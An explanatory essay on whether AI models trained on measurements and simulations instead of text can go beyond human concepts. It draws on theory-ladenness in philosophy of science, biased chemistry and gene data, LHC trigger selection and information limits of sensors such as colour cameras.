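# Theory-laden measurement: how far scientific data can take AI beyond human concepts

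## The claim that measurements free AI from human concepts

A measurement is theory-laden if how people made it or what its results mean depends on theoretical assumptions. On most accounts, all scientific measurements are theory-laden. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if certain claims about thermometers are true, whether or not the nurse has thought about them. Philosophers of science have argued about this for more than a century, mainly because they wanted to know whether data that depend on theory can still test theory.

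Several groups now train large AI models on telescope images, sensor records and physics simulations instead of text, and some of the people involved hope that these models will learn things about nature that human writing doesn't contain. Whether they can depends a good deal on how much the data already reflects people's choices of question, variable, scale and category.

### What a model inherits from text

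A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns mostly by predicting the next word or word fragment in a passage. The model assigns a probability to each possible fragment, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the one that came next more probable. This is called self-supervised learning because the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human labels.

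A model trained to predict human writing picks up human concepts because they are very useful for that task. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) treats this as a benefit. Language puts abstract concepts, such as exact number, into a compact form that makes them easier to reason with, and people rely largely on language to know more than they have experienced themselves. The worry is that if no physicist has ever drawn a certain distinction, no sentence in the corpus expresses it, and a model trained to predict those sentences gains little by drawing it.

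People state this worry at very different strengths. Fast Company Middle East used Plato's cave to say that training on text gives a model "humanity's shadows on the wall" and no access to the world. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) goes further and limits a language model's novelty to interpolation within the convex hull of its training corpus, which is the set of all weighted averages of the points in it. This can't be right as a claim about new results, since language models have proved mathematical statements that nobody had proved before. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) leans the other way, arguing that if AI scientists keep succeeding, then sophisticated scientific reasoning can emerge from systems grounded mainly in language, without an explicit model of the world.

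A narrower worry about vocabulary remains. A new proof can consist entirely of old concepts. A text-trained model could coin a new concept, but most of its training rewards it for continuing text as people would.

### The proposed way out

Polymathic AI is a research collaboration that began in 2023 with support from the Simons Foundation, an American science funder. The foundation's *Scientists Begin Building AI for Scientific Discovery Using Tech Behind ChatGPT* (2023) said at the launch that ChatGPT deals in words and sentences, while the new models would learn from numerical data and physics simulations. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho, who leads Polymathic AI, told Rachel Tompa in *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* that the idea began at a physics conference where there was a lot of talk about chatbots solving major scientific problems. Ho wondered how that would work, given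 that the models had seen only text, web images and videos and were "not grounded in physical reality". Ho said of Polymathic's own models that "we are teaching them to speak the language of the universe."

Ho (2026) argues at greater length in *Building an AI Polymath* that for real discoveries "we need to go beyond the scientific literature and code repositories", to data from telescopes, temperature sensors, medical imagers and pressure sensors. Ho also reports that, with enough data, large models seem able to learn fundamental laws without engineers building symmetries or conservation laws into the network. Building in a conservation law gives the model a piece of human physics, so a model that learns the law without that help has at least not received it that way.

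"We might uncover patterns that no human can see," said Miles Cranmer, who leads the collaboration's team in Cambridge, when the University of Cambridge announced two large Polymathic datasets in December 2024. Cranmer's reason was that nobody has ever had both such breadth of scientific knowledge and the ability to compress it into a single framework. That reason would apply about as well to a model trained on every paper in every field, so it doesn't show that measurements are freer of human concepts than papers are. Cranmer's doubts about a language model for astrophysics were also practical, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science Literate AI* (2025), because a system that handles numbers badly is no use for simulating massive fluid systems.

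Wang Jian, who directs Zhejiang Lab in China, comes closer to the conceptual claim. In a talk that 赵 (2026) reported for a Chinese science newspaper in *王坚：科学基础模型不是大语言模型的一个“垂直应用”*, Wang said that the boundaries between the sciences come from the limits of human understanding, and that a scientific foundation model (a large model trained on broad scientific data for many tasks) would let people treat science as a whole. He also compared scientific data to unhusked rice, because it needs processing before a model can use it. By his count, that processing took six years for the protein structures behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor.

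The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published a case for funding "natural law models", which it defines as scientific AI models explicitly designed to learn underlying phenomena from experimental data or physics-based simulations. It argues that modern datasets hold regularities nobody has extracted, because the data are often too complex, noisy or high-dimensional for traditional analysis. Despite the name, the Institute says, these models need not encode finished theories, and often yield intermediate representations or good rules of thumb that guide further work. They can also learn invalid approximations, so someone has to check what they learn.

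All of these people use "data" to mean both observations and simulations. Polymathic's Multimodal Universe holds hundreds of millions of astronomical observations. Its other collection, the Well, holds more than 15 terabytes of numerical simulations, which computers produced by solving equations that physicists had written down. Tompa reports that Polymathic's fluid model, Walrus, learned from the Well, and its astronomy model, AION-1, from telescope data. Schmidt Sciences, which funds Ho's work, writes that the models learn from "raw data" in the same sentence that describes the Well as a curated collection of simulations. Even if telescope data could free AI from human physics, simulations seem unlikely to.

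### Anderson's end of theory

The hope is older than these models. Chris Anderson (2008), then editor in chief of *Wired*, stated it without qualification in *The End of Theory*, writing that "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" and "Correlation is enough." He took Google as the example to follow, because it had successfully ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, without analyzing what the pages meant. He argued that science could do the same by collecting data on a huge scale, looking for patterns first and finding a context for them later.

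The essay's best example was the work of the biologist J. Craig Venter, who began sequencing DNA from the ocean in 2003 and from the air in 2005. Anderson credited Venter with discovering thousands of previously unknown species while knowing almost nothing about how they looked or lived. For each species, Venter had only a stretch of DNA unlike any other in the database.

It is a good case, but it supports less than Anderson wanted. No book contained those sequences, so the facts were new. Getting from "unfamiliar sequence" to "new species" still needs a theory of heredity, a database that other biologists had filled, and some view of what a species is, none of which came from the new data. Ho wants to turn trained models into insight, expects that insight to come as equations, and has no wish to end theory. Polymathic therefore shares Anderson's confidence in data but not Anderson's indifference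 to explanation.

### Theory-ladenness

Philosophers had the ideas needed for an answer long before 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces one central point to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that nobody can interpret an instrument without some substantive assumptions about the quantity it is supposed to measure. In 1958 the American philosopher Norwood Hanson argued that seeing is itself theory-laden.

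Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, extended the argument in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) describes his examples. In one, people briefly shown a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one. In another, Kuhn imagined Galileo and an Aristotelian physicist watching the same stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian, who thinks of the stone as struggling to fall, records its weight, its starting height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo, who thinks of constrained circular motion, records the radius, the angle and the time per swing. The second example applies directly to machine learning. A model trained on the Aristotelian's measurements could not learn the law connecting a pendulum's length to its period, because he recorded neither quantity.

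For a while this seemed to threaten science itself, because a theory that shapes its own evidence might never fail a test. According to the encyclopedia, whether that happens depends on how the theory enters the measurement. Robert Millikan used the idea that electric charge comes in equal units to motivate and describe his oil-drop measurements, yet the results might well have shown that it doesn't. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier a test in which one adds a gas to a sample over water and reads the change in water level. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release. Lavoisier gave up phlogiston and took the same change as a measure of oxygen, but he went on reporting the same levels.

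The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says philosophers have largely given up looking for a purely observational basis for science, and now see theory and data as "usefully intertwined". On this view, a number is useful only in light of some theory. A scientist can do little with a figure in a notebook until she knows it is a patient's temperature. The entry quotes the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that even raw data reflect how researchers selected and organised them.

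This consensus does not by itself refute the escape claim. The philosophers had human users in mind, who must interpret a reading before it can count for or against anything. A neural network can predict the next number in a series without being told that the number is a temperature. So a defender of the claim can grant that people need theory to use data and still deny that the data contain much theory. How good this reply is depends on exactly what the data file contains.

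### Indications and outcomes, data and phenomena

Philosophers who study measurement through its models distinguish instrument indications from measurement outcomes, although the word "reading" can refer to either. An instrument indication is the instrument's final state, such as a voltage or the height of a column of mercury. A measurement outcome is a claim about the measured object, usually with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty, such as "the patient's temperature is 38.2 °C, give or take 0.1 °C."

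With a mercury thermometer, the step from indication to outcome is so familiar that people miss it. The indication is a length. To get a temperature from it, one has to assume that mercury expands with heat in a known way, that the scale was marked correctly, and that the bulb stayed in the patient's mouth long enough to reach the patient's temperature. If one of these assumptions changes, the same length supports a different outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about measurement in general. It also discusses an apparent circle, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, which assumes the thing being tested. One can avoid the circle by checking the mercury against an instrument that works on another principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer.

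Every number in a file of temperatures is therefore an outcome, already converted from an instrument's indication using these assumptions. A network can process the numbers without using their meaning, but it can't undo the conversion unless someone has also kept the indications.

James Bogen and James Woodward (1988) draw the second distinction, between data and phenomena, in *Saving the Phenomena*. They argue that scientific theories mostly explain phenomena, which are stable features of the world that people infer from data, rather than the data themselves. The melting point of lead is one example. Someone heats a little powdered lead in a thin glass tube with a temperature sensor fixed to the outside, and notes the reading when the lead changes colour, which marks melting. Repeated trials on the same sample give slightly different numbers. Each reading x is the true melting point T plus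 an error e, and e is the sum of many small influences, including the gap between the lead and the sensor and the observer's reaction time.

If these influences are independent, similar in size, additive, and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the readings will form roughly a bell curve around T. The average of n readings is then a good estimate of T, with a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the readings. The result might be 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, even if no single reading was 327.5. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near that temperature, but not why the fourth reading was higher than the third.

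The formula implies that taking four times as many readings halves the standard error, but more readings don't remove systematic error. If the sensor always reads half a degree high, the average gets closer to a value that is half a degree too high. Bogen and Woodward's reasoning applies only once systematic error is gone, and removing it requires knowledge of the apparatus.

A model trained by self-supervision on such records learns to predict the data, which mix the phenomena with everything else that affected the recording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, the heavy tread of his teacher A.V. Hill on the stairs outside shook the equipment and showed up in the numbers. A network trained on Katz's records would predict them better if it learned something about footsteps, which nobody had framed as a variable.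 In a sense the network would have escaped human framing, but by learning about the building rather than about nerves.

### Selection, encoding and content

People can shape the selection, encoding and content of data. Selection is the choice of which objects and properties to record, and where and when to record them. Encoding is the choice of variables and scales used to record them. Content is the particular values recorded.

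| | Selection | Encoding | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written account of the weather | The writer picks the subject | The writer picks the words | The writer decides what to assert |
| A thermometer log | People pick the site, the hours and the quantity | People pick the scale and the rounding | The air sets the value, by way of the mercury and its calibration |
| A weather simulation | People pick the region and the variables | People pick the grid and the units | Equations that people wrote fix the value |

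People determine the selection, encoding and content of text. Even an honest eyewitness report contains only what the witness thought to assert. People also choose what a thermometer log records and how it is encoded, but nobody decided that Tuesday's value would be 17.3 rather than 16.9. The claim that measurements free AI from human concepts depends on this difference between the two kinds of training data. Measured values can surprise people who have fixed everything else, as they could have surprised Millikan.

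Calling something a measurement doesn't guarantee the asymmetry. If a technician used a statistical model to fill in a missing value, that value has partly human content. Simulations have lost most of the asymmetry, although their results can still be surprising, because people who write down equations don't automatically know all the solutions. Selection can also shape a dataset more than anyone would guess from the finished file. Sean Carroll's *What Good is a Theory?* (2008) responded to Anderson with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces far more data than anyone can store, so a "trigger" quickly selects which collisions to keep. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human records, which would move some of the selecting to the machine. For data that people have already collected, one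 has to trace how each dataset was produced, step by step, to see who or what fixed the values.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that measurements let AI escape human concepts has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a model trained on measurements can find facts nobody has written down. The strong version is that it can form concepts that people lack, or could not form at all.

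The weak claim is hard to deny, and Venter's sequences are nearly enough to establish it. The Institute for Progress gives a more recent example. Researchers trained a model to recognise different types of synapse, the junctions between nerve cells, and experts then extracted from it visual characteristics of those types that researchers had missed. This was a discovery, but it was about types that the task had named in advance, so it added to an existing classification without changing the categories. The Institute also says that GenCast, a successful AI weather model on its list, has discovered no new weather phenomena.

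Good evidence for the strong claim would be a quantity that a model computes internally, that its predictions depend on, and that corresponds to nothing in the field's vocabulary. Good predictions alone aren't enough, because a model can predict well by applying familiar concepts more accurately than people do. People may also lack a concept that they could still reach. Ho's programme includes distilling trained networks into short equations that a physicist can read. Where that works, the concept was within human reach, but people hadn't got there yet. Where it fails, it will be difficult to tell whether the network has a concept beyond human grasp or only a set of correlations that don't amount to a concept. Cranmer's "no human can see" could mean that people lack the concept or that they could not reach it, and the reason Cranmer gives supports the first, milder reading.

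One position is that measurements do escape human framing, given enough of them from enough sources. Anderson held this view outright, and Wang comes close to it. Its best argument is that networks have no need of interpretation. Another position is that measurements don't escape human framing, because every dataset is the product of human choices made before any data are collected. Longino's remark suggests this view. The philosopher Mel Andrews extends the argument from the data to the learning system itself, as do Termine, Ratti and Facchini.

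The third position is that measurements partly escape human concepts, some more than others. Ho's essay is closer to this position than the line about the language of the universe suggests. Ho writes that scientific datasets are full of instrument specifications, calibration protocols and basic physical assumptions, and wants experts to do the first rounds of curation. Ho also proposes giving the model this background information along with the numbers so that it can learn how to preprocess them, which would be unnecessary if the numbers could be understood on their own. On this view, no single answer covers all measurements. Training data can include both a telescope image of a galaxy and a simulated supernova, but only the telescope image has pixels that depend on what was actually in the sky.

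## Choosing what to measure and what to keep

In Kuhn's pendulum example, the Aristotelian records the stone's weight, starting height and time to rest, while Galileo records the string's length, the angle and the time per swing. The Aristotelian's notebook omits the time per swing, and it also combines the length L and the angle θ into one number, the starting height h = L(1 − cos θ). A stone raised by 10 cm may hang on a one-metre string pulled 26° aside or on a two-metre string pulled 18° aside. The first takes about two seconds per swing and the second nearly three, but the recorded height is the same. The time to rest may depend slightly on the length because of air resistance, but more trials recorded the same way would still leave out the time per swing.

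The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the comparison as a thought experiment about salience, meaning which features of a scene people think are worth attending to. It replies to Kuhn that interests change and people can correct for what they once ignored, so the influence of theory on salience is "neither inevitable nor irremediable". Correcting is easy with a pendulum, because anyone can hang the stone up again and time it. A model that learns from a fixed dataset can't go back and measure what was ignored. How much this matters depends on what people left out and whether anyone can still measure it.

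### Popular chemicals

Chemists can repeat most reactions, so chemistry is a good field for finding out what researchers' habits leave out of the data. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic molecule that shapes the crystal. A public database held 5,010 such structures, made with 415 different amines, and 70 of those amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. The laboratory's own notebooks were skewed too, because students had run almost every reaction at pH 8, the value in the first published recipe, during three years of work on one family of these compounds.

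The team tested whether the popular amines are better at making crystals. They took 55 amines that anyone can buy, 27 of them popular and 28 unpopular or absent from the database. For each, they planned ten reactions, with the acidity and the amount of amine drawn at random. The students who ran and scored the reactions didn't know which amines were popular. After 548 reactions, 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) had produced a good crystal at least once, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that chemists had settled on the amines that work. Cost and availability didn't explain the preference either.

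The team then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random reactions, with the same 37 amines in both sets. They tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines. The best model trained on human-chosen reactions was right 69% of the time, and the best trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. Of the reactions that worked, the first model found 46% and the second found 85%. Human choices had also hidden some of the chemistry. Certain properties of the amines, such as whether the molecule contains rings, mattered to the accuracy of the model trained on random reactions but not to the accuracy of the other.

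The test reactions were random too, which gave the model trained on random reactions an advantage. Jia and colleagues then ran a fairer test in the laboratory, using reactions that only one of the two models expected to succeed. For two amines, both models had made such predictions, and the one trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions had made any, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. The human-chosen data seems to have supported good predictions close to what people had already tried, but very few elsewhere.

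Human framing remained in this experiment despite the use of chance. The team fixed the other ingredients, the temperature and the heating time, kept the acidity within chemically sensible bounds, made values near the published recipe the most likely, and counted only a crystal big enough for X-ray work as a success. Random selection broke a habit, but only within a range that chemists had set. Laboratories where AI picks the experiments also need someone to set that range.

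### Popular genes

Biologists have likewise concentrated on a small share of human genes. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5% of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. Early discovery has a lasting effect on which genes get studied. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

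Unlike the popularity of the amines, the attention genes get partly reflects the genes themselves. The most-studied genes are around three to five times more likely than the least-studied to be sensitive to damaging mutations, or to turn up in genome-wide searches for links to disease and other traits, but they get about 13 times the attention. Stoeger and colleagues could predict a gene's publication count fairly well from 15 properties, including the length of the gene and how much RNA and protein cells make from it. They note that researchers had long suspected these properties of making a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding how often biologists had studied related genes in animals and other model organisms made the prediction almost perfect.

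*A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, from 2025, found that the bias in what databases record about the functions of human proteins has stayed high. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, from 2026, adds that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active at lower levels and in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study with standard methods. The bias therefore comes partly from social causes and partly from the limits of the available instruments and laboratory animals. A model trained on the literature would inherit both kinds of bias.

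### The trigger at the Large Hadron Collider

A chemist who didn't test pH 5 can go back and try it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, have to choose which data to keep while the experiment runs, and they can't recover the rest. Bunches of protons cross in the collider 40 million times a second. At peak, these crossings produce about a billion proton collisions per second, according to the collaboration that runs CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors. A selection system called the trigger picks out the few crossings that there is room to store. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event.

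*The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) describes how this works at ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector. Custom electronics first process coarse information from the parts of the detector that measure energy and those that detect muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. This stage cuts 40 million crossings a second to about 100,000. Software running on around 60,000 processor cores then reconstructs the remaining crossings in much finer detail, usually within 300 milliseconds, and keeps about 3,000 a second for the main physics record, or roughly one in 13,000 of the original crossings.

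Physicists can also record more events by keeping less data about each one. A separate ATLAS stream stores 4.5 kilobytes per event instead of 1.5 megabytes, which let it save up to 6,000 events a second in 2022. The stream leaves out most of what the detector registered about those events.

The criteria come largely from theory. Karaca (2017), in *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation*, traces how ATLAS physicists drew up their "trigger menu", the list of these criteria. They started from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, and proposed extensions of it such as supersymmetry, and worked out which stable particles the Higgs boson and the hypothetical new particles would leave behind. They then set the trigger to accept events containing those stable particles above certain energies. An entry such as "2e15i" would require at least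 two electrons, each isolated from other particles and with at least 15 gigaelectronvolts of energy transverse to the beam. Karaca concludes that the data are theory-laden before anyone analyses them, because the theories under test helped determine what counts as data.

*Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) more bluntly calls this kind of triggering data compression with large losses. Nothing of value is lost if theorists have guessed correctly where new physics lies, but the book adds that their record of guessing at the LHC "is not a success story". *Unveiling Hidden Physics at the LHC* (2021) criticizes standard triggers for revealing only physics predicted by theories that are already known, or popular enough for someone to have designed a trigger for them.

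That complaint goes a little too far. A rule that accepts energetic electrons accepts them whatever produced them, including processes that no theorist has thought of. Karaca similarly argues in *A case study in experimental exploration* (2017) that the selection depends on theory but is not driven by the theories under test, and that theory helps make the experiment's exploration possible. The serious losses are events that meet none of the criteria on the menu, for instance because their energy is spread over many soft particles.

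### Triggers that look for anything unusual

CMS now runs two triggers designed to reduce those losses. Both use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on ordinary collisions, it rebuilds those well and strange ones badly, so a large error marks an event as anomalous. The training uses no description of what new physics would look like. The training data are "zero-bias" events. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains that a random trigger picks these events without favouring any physics signature.

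AXOL1TL works on objects that earlier electronics have identified, such as candidate muons and jets (sprays of particles), while CICADA works on the pattern of energy deposits before any such identification. Both triggers have to be extremely fast, so the engineers simplified them. In 2024 AXOL1TL ran only the compressing half of its network and computed its score from the compressed numbers. CICADA uses a small network trained to imitate the scores of a larger one.

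The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports the results from 2024. The two triggers selected more than four billion events. Almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been permanently lost, because no other first-stage trigger, including 141 purpose-built ones, accepted them. Many of these events fall below the other triggers' energy thresholds.

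Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, checks whether the scores are meaningful. Among events with two muons, AXOL1TL's selection shows clear peaks at the masses of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, and it enriches the rarer Z more strongly. Vami takes this as a sign that an algorithm without a physics model concentrates on the events "a physicist would consider interesting". This is reassuring about the scores, but it is weak evidence that the triggers catch what physicists would have overlooked. The 740 million rescued events are better evidence, but nobody has yet searched them for new particles.

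CMS has completed a related search in data that ordinary triggers had kept, using five anomaly-detection methods to look for pairs of unusual jets. The largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations, short of the five that particle physicists require for a discovery. But in a test on a sample of recorded jets, one of the methods did pick out a real particle, the top quark, without labels, and physicists could then measure its mass and other properties from the selected events.

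Newer versions are running. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports on the 2025 version of AXOL1TL, which scores events by the error in reconstructing them. For most simulated test signals, it catches more signal events than its predecessor at the same total rate. ATLAS has cautiously deployed its first anomaly trigger, GELATO. The first stage accepts one event per second, against a target of 500 per second, and the second stage accepts one every ten seconds, against a target of ten per second.

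The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that the training data, the way the detector's signals are represented and the design of the network each bias these triggers. In practice, the triggers favour events with many particles and high total energy, most of which the ordinary menu keeps anyway. An event that is new but easy to rebuild gets a low score.

King (2025), in *Deep Learning and Model Independence*, distinguishes two models that a search can depend on, a target model, which specifies the new thing, and a background model, which specifies what is normal. Anomaly detection removes most of the dependence on a target model but still needs a background model, so in King's view independence from models comes in degrees. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the idea of degrees, arguing that all inductive inference needs both theory and data and that neither contribution can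 be measured. Andrews may be right about inference in general, but King's view better fits the narrower matter of selection, because one can count the events that the old selection criteria would have discarded.

### Under-sampling and exclusion

The effect of any such filter on the frequencies in a dataset follows from Bayes' rule:

P(x | recorded) = P(recorded | x) P(x) / P(recorded)

Here P(x) is how often a type of event x happens in the world, P(recorded | x) is the chance that such an event enters the dataset, and P(recorded) is the chance that an event of any type does. The left-hand side is the frequency of x in the data used to train the model.

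Suppose x happens once in 1,000 events, and the filter records a tenth of the x events and all of the others. Then P(recorded) is 0.1 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.999 = 0.9991, and the share of x among the records is 0.0001 / 0.9991, or about one in 10,000. A million records will contain about a hundred cases. If the filter never records x, the numerator is zero, and the records will contain no cases of x, however many are collected.

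We can correct under-sampling if we know the probability of recording each case. If one in ten cases of x was recorded, we count each record ten times, so a hundred records represent the thousand cases that occurred. Collider physicists do this routinely. For very common processes, they use "prescaled" triggers. *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup* (2016) explains that these triggers discard events at random and keep a known fraction 1/p. Each remaining event then gets a weight of p. For other triggers, physicists have to measure the probability. *Introduction to the LHC experiments* (2010) recommends running backup triggers to do this, because selection thresholds distort every measurement.

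Weighting the records doesn't restore the lost precision. A count of 100 has a statistical uncertainty of about 10%, and multiplying it by ten leaves that percentage unchanged, whereas a real count of 1,000 would have an uncertainty of about 3%. Weighting can't repair exclusion at all, because the weight is one divided by the recording probability, which is zero, and there are no records to weight. People can still guess at what is missing by extending a theory or a trend into the gap, but the content then comes from their guess rather than from measurement.

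A very small chance of being recorded can amount to exclusion in practice. At the LHC, a process that happens once in a trillion crossings occurs about every seven hours. A random trigger that keeps one crossing in a million would record it about once in 800 years of continuous running. Zero-bias data are therefore almost useless for finding rare processes directly, though they are good for teaching a network what is normal.

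The chemists' problem was different again, because no one can say how likely a chemist was to try a given amine at pH 5. If chemists select reactions only by their conditions, a model may still learn correctly what happens under those conditions, and will just lack data on the rest. If they also keep mainly the successes, the model will overestimate how often reactions work. Suppose a reaction works half the time, and chemists publish every success but only one failure in twenty. About 95% of the published attempts will then be successes. Chemistry World quotes Joshua Schrier, who co-wrote the amine study, on "dark reactions", the failed attempts that the literature usually leaves out.

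The formula describes missing rows in a table, but the Aristotelian's notebook is missing a column, so reweighting his trials wouldn't help, no matter how many he had made.

### Records that nobody asked for

The best reply to all this is that many datasets contain far more than any one question required. A weather station logs the pressure every hour whether or not anyone has a hypothesis to test. Even the LHC's triggers keep many collisions that no one selected. In the current run, an ATLAS bunch crossing contains about 60 proton collisions on average, so when one of them satisfies the trigger, the detector records dozens of others with it. *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup* proposes using these other collisions as a zero-bias sample.

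Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies that had measured gene activity across the whole genome. Together the studies detected significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. The 18,295 genes had previously been studied about as much as human genes in general, while the 161 had been studied much more. The experiments had therefore detected the neglected genes, and Richardson and colleagues conclude that authors abandon them between finishing the experiment and reporting the results.

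This supports training on measurements. A model that read only those titles and abstracts would learn about 161 of the affected genes, while a model trained on the underlying tables would have data on more than a hundred times as many. The extra data also make later discoveries in the archives possible.

But broad surveys also have gaps. When Stoeger and colleagues assembled 430 features for each human gene, mostly from genome-wide experiments and gene sequences, a third of the officially named genes lacked at least one feature. Large gene-disabling screens had no data on about 13% of genes, and a survey of tissues and cell lines detected no RNA from 6%. The genes with gaps also tended to have fewer publications. So the broadest surveys miss some of the same genes that biologists neglect, and a model trained on the resulting tables would lack data on them too.

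Even a broad survey records only the quantities people chose to measure. One that measures RNA from every gene in every tissue will include genes that nobody cared about, but it still records only RNA, because people had a theory in which RNA matters and built machines to count it. If cells also depend on something nobody has built a detector for, surveying more tissues won't add it to the data.

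## How sensors are designed and calibrated

Once people have chosen a quantity to measure, they need an instrument that responds to it. Every instrument responds to some differences in the world and not to others, and a model trained on its readings can't recover a difference that didn't affect them. Information theory makes this limit exact and helps show what a model can still learn within it.

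### The limit a sensor sets

The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it as

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) illustrates this with playing cards. An unknown suit has four equally likely values, or two bits of uncertainty. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits, or one bit, so the colour carries one bit of information about the suit, whereas the card's number carries none.

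Now let W be the state of the world, Y the sensor's readings and M the trained model. If the model meets the world only through the readings, the three form a chain, W → Y → M, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;Y)

The model can't contain more information about the world than the readings did. Someone who already has the readings learns nothing more about the world from the model, so the readings and the model together carry exactly I(W;Y). Together they must also carry at least as much as the model alone, which carries I(W;M). I(W;M) is therefore at most I(W;Y), and the two are equal when training discards nothing relevant. For example, the number of heads contains as much information about a coin's bias as the full record of tosses.

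Chodrow adds the proviso that there must be no "additional information sources", but most real models have some. When an engineer builds a conservation law into a network or a curator labels the images, they add knowledge that didn't come from the sensor. The inequality still holds if we count these contributions as part of Y, but then it no longer describes the sensor alone. Human knowledge is thus one of the things that can take a model past the limits of its sensor, which is a slight problem for anyone hoping to escape human concepts.

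The limit is also hard to quantify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the measurement scientist Luca Mari warns that nobody can know an object's state exactly without measuring it, whereas an engineer testing a telephone line can know the message exactly before sending it.

The inequality doesn't limit the concepts a model can form from the information it gets. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Patterns form that travel across the grid and interact in predictable ways, although the rules mention only single cells and their neighbours. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by applying the rules alone, but a learner with limited power predicts better by recognising the patterns as moving objects. Similarly, the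 game-playing system AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing itself.

Standard information theory counts almost none of this as a gain, because it assumes an observer who can work out every consequence of the rules. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee the structure will be useful for any particular task.

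So a model could in principle form a new concept from an ordinary temperature log, but it could learn the day's pollen count from that log only to the extent that pollen varies with temperature.

### Three numbers per pixel

A colour camera shows how much a sensor can lose. Light reaching the camera has some intensity at every wavelength, and this pattern of intensities is its spectrum. Fu, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*, work with special images that sample the spectrum every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, which gives 31 numbers per pixel. An ordinary camera records three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each is a weighted sum of the 31, with weights that depend on the camera's filters:

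y = sQ

Here s is the list of 31 intensities, Q is a table of weights with 31 rows and three columns, and y is the pixel. Three equations can't determine 31 unknowns. If the three filters respond independently, there are 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without changing the pixel. For example, if each filter passed light at 580 and 590 nanometres equally well, moving some energy from one wavelength to the other would change the spectrum but not the pixel. Real filters aren't so simple, but some combination of changes always leaves the pixel the same. Colour scientists use the term metamers for different spectra that produce the same colour.

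One scene in a public dataset contains a real red pepper and a fake one. A point on one pepper has the pixel values (86, 21, 10), and a point on the other has (86, 21, 8). The spectra at these points differ substantially at the red end, but a neural network trained to reconstruct spectra from colour images gave almost the same spectrum for both, which matched neither. Fu and colleagues then altered the spectra in a larger dataset while keeping the colour images nearly the same. Errors rose sharply for every pre-trained network they tested.

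Better networks won't solve this when the pixels are identical and nothing else in the image helps. Tulsiani derives Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate based on how much information is missing. If a pepper is equally likely to be real or fake and both kinds give the same pixel, one bit of uncertainty remains, and no method can be right more than half the time. If four equally likely materials give the same pixel, any method will be wrong at least three times in four.

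How much information the camera loses depends on how often real spectra differ in ways it misses, so the loss is not simply 28/31. *Hyperspectral recovery from RGB images using Gaussian Processes* (2018) explains that recovery can work if the spectra a camera records vary in only a few ways and metamers among them are rare. Both conditions seem roughly true of everyday scenes. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* compared about 203 million pairs of surfaces under realistic lighting and found that about six pairs in 100,000 were nearly the same colour to a person with normal vision. For people with red-green colour blindness, the figure was roughly 14 times as high.

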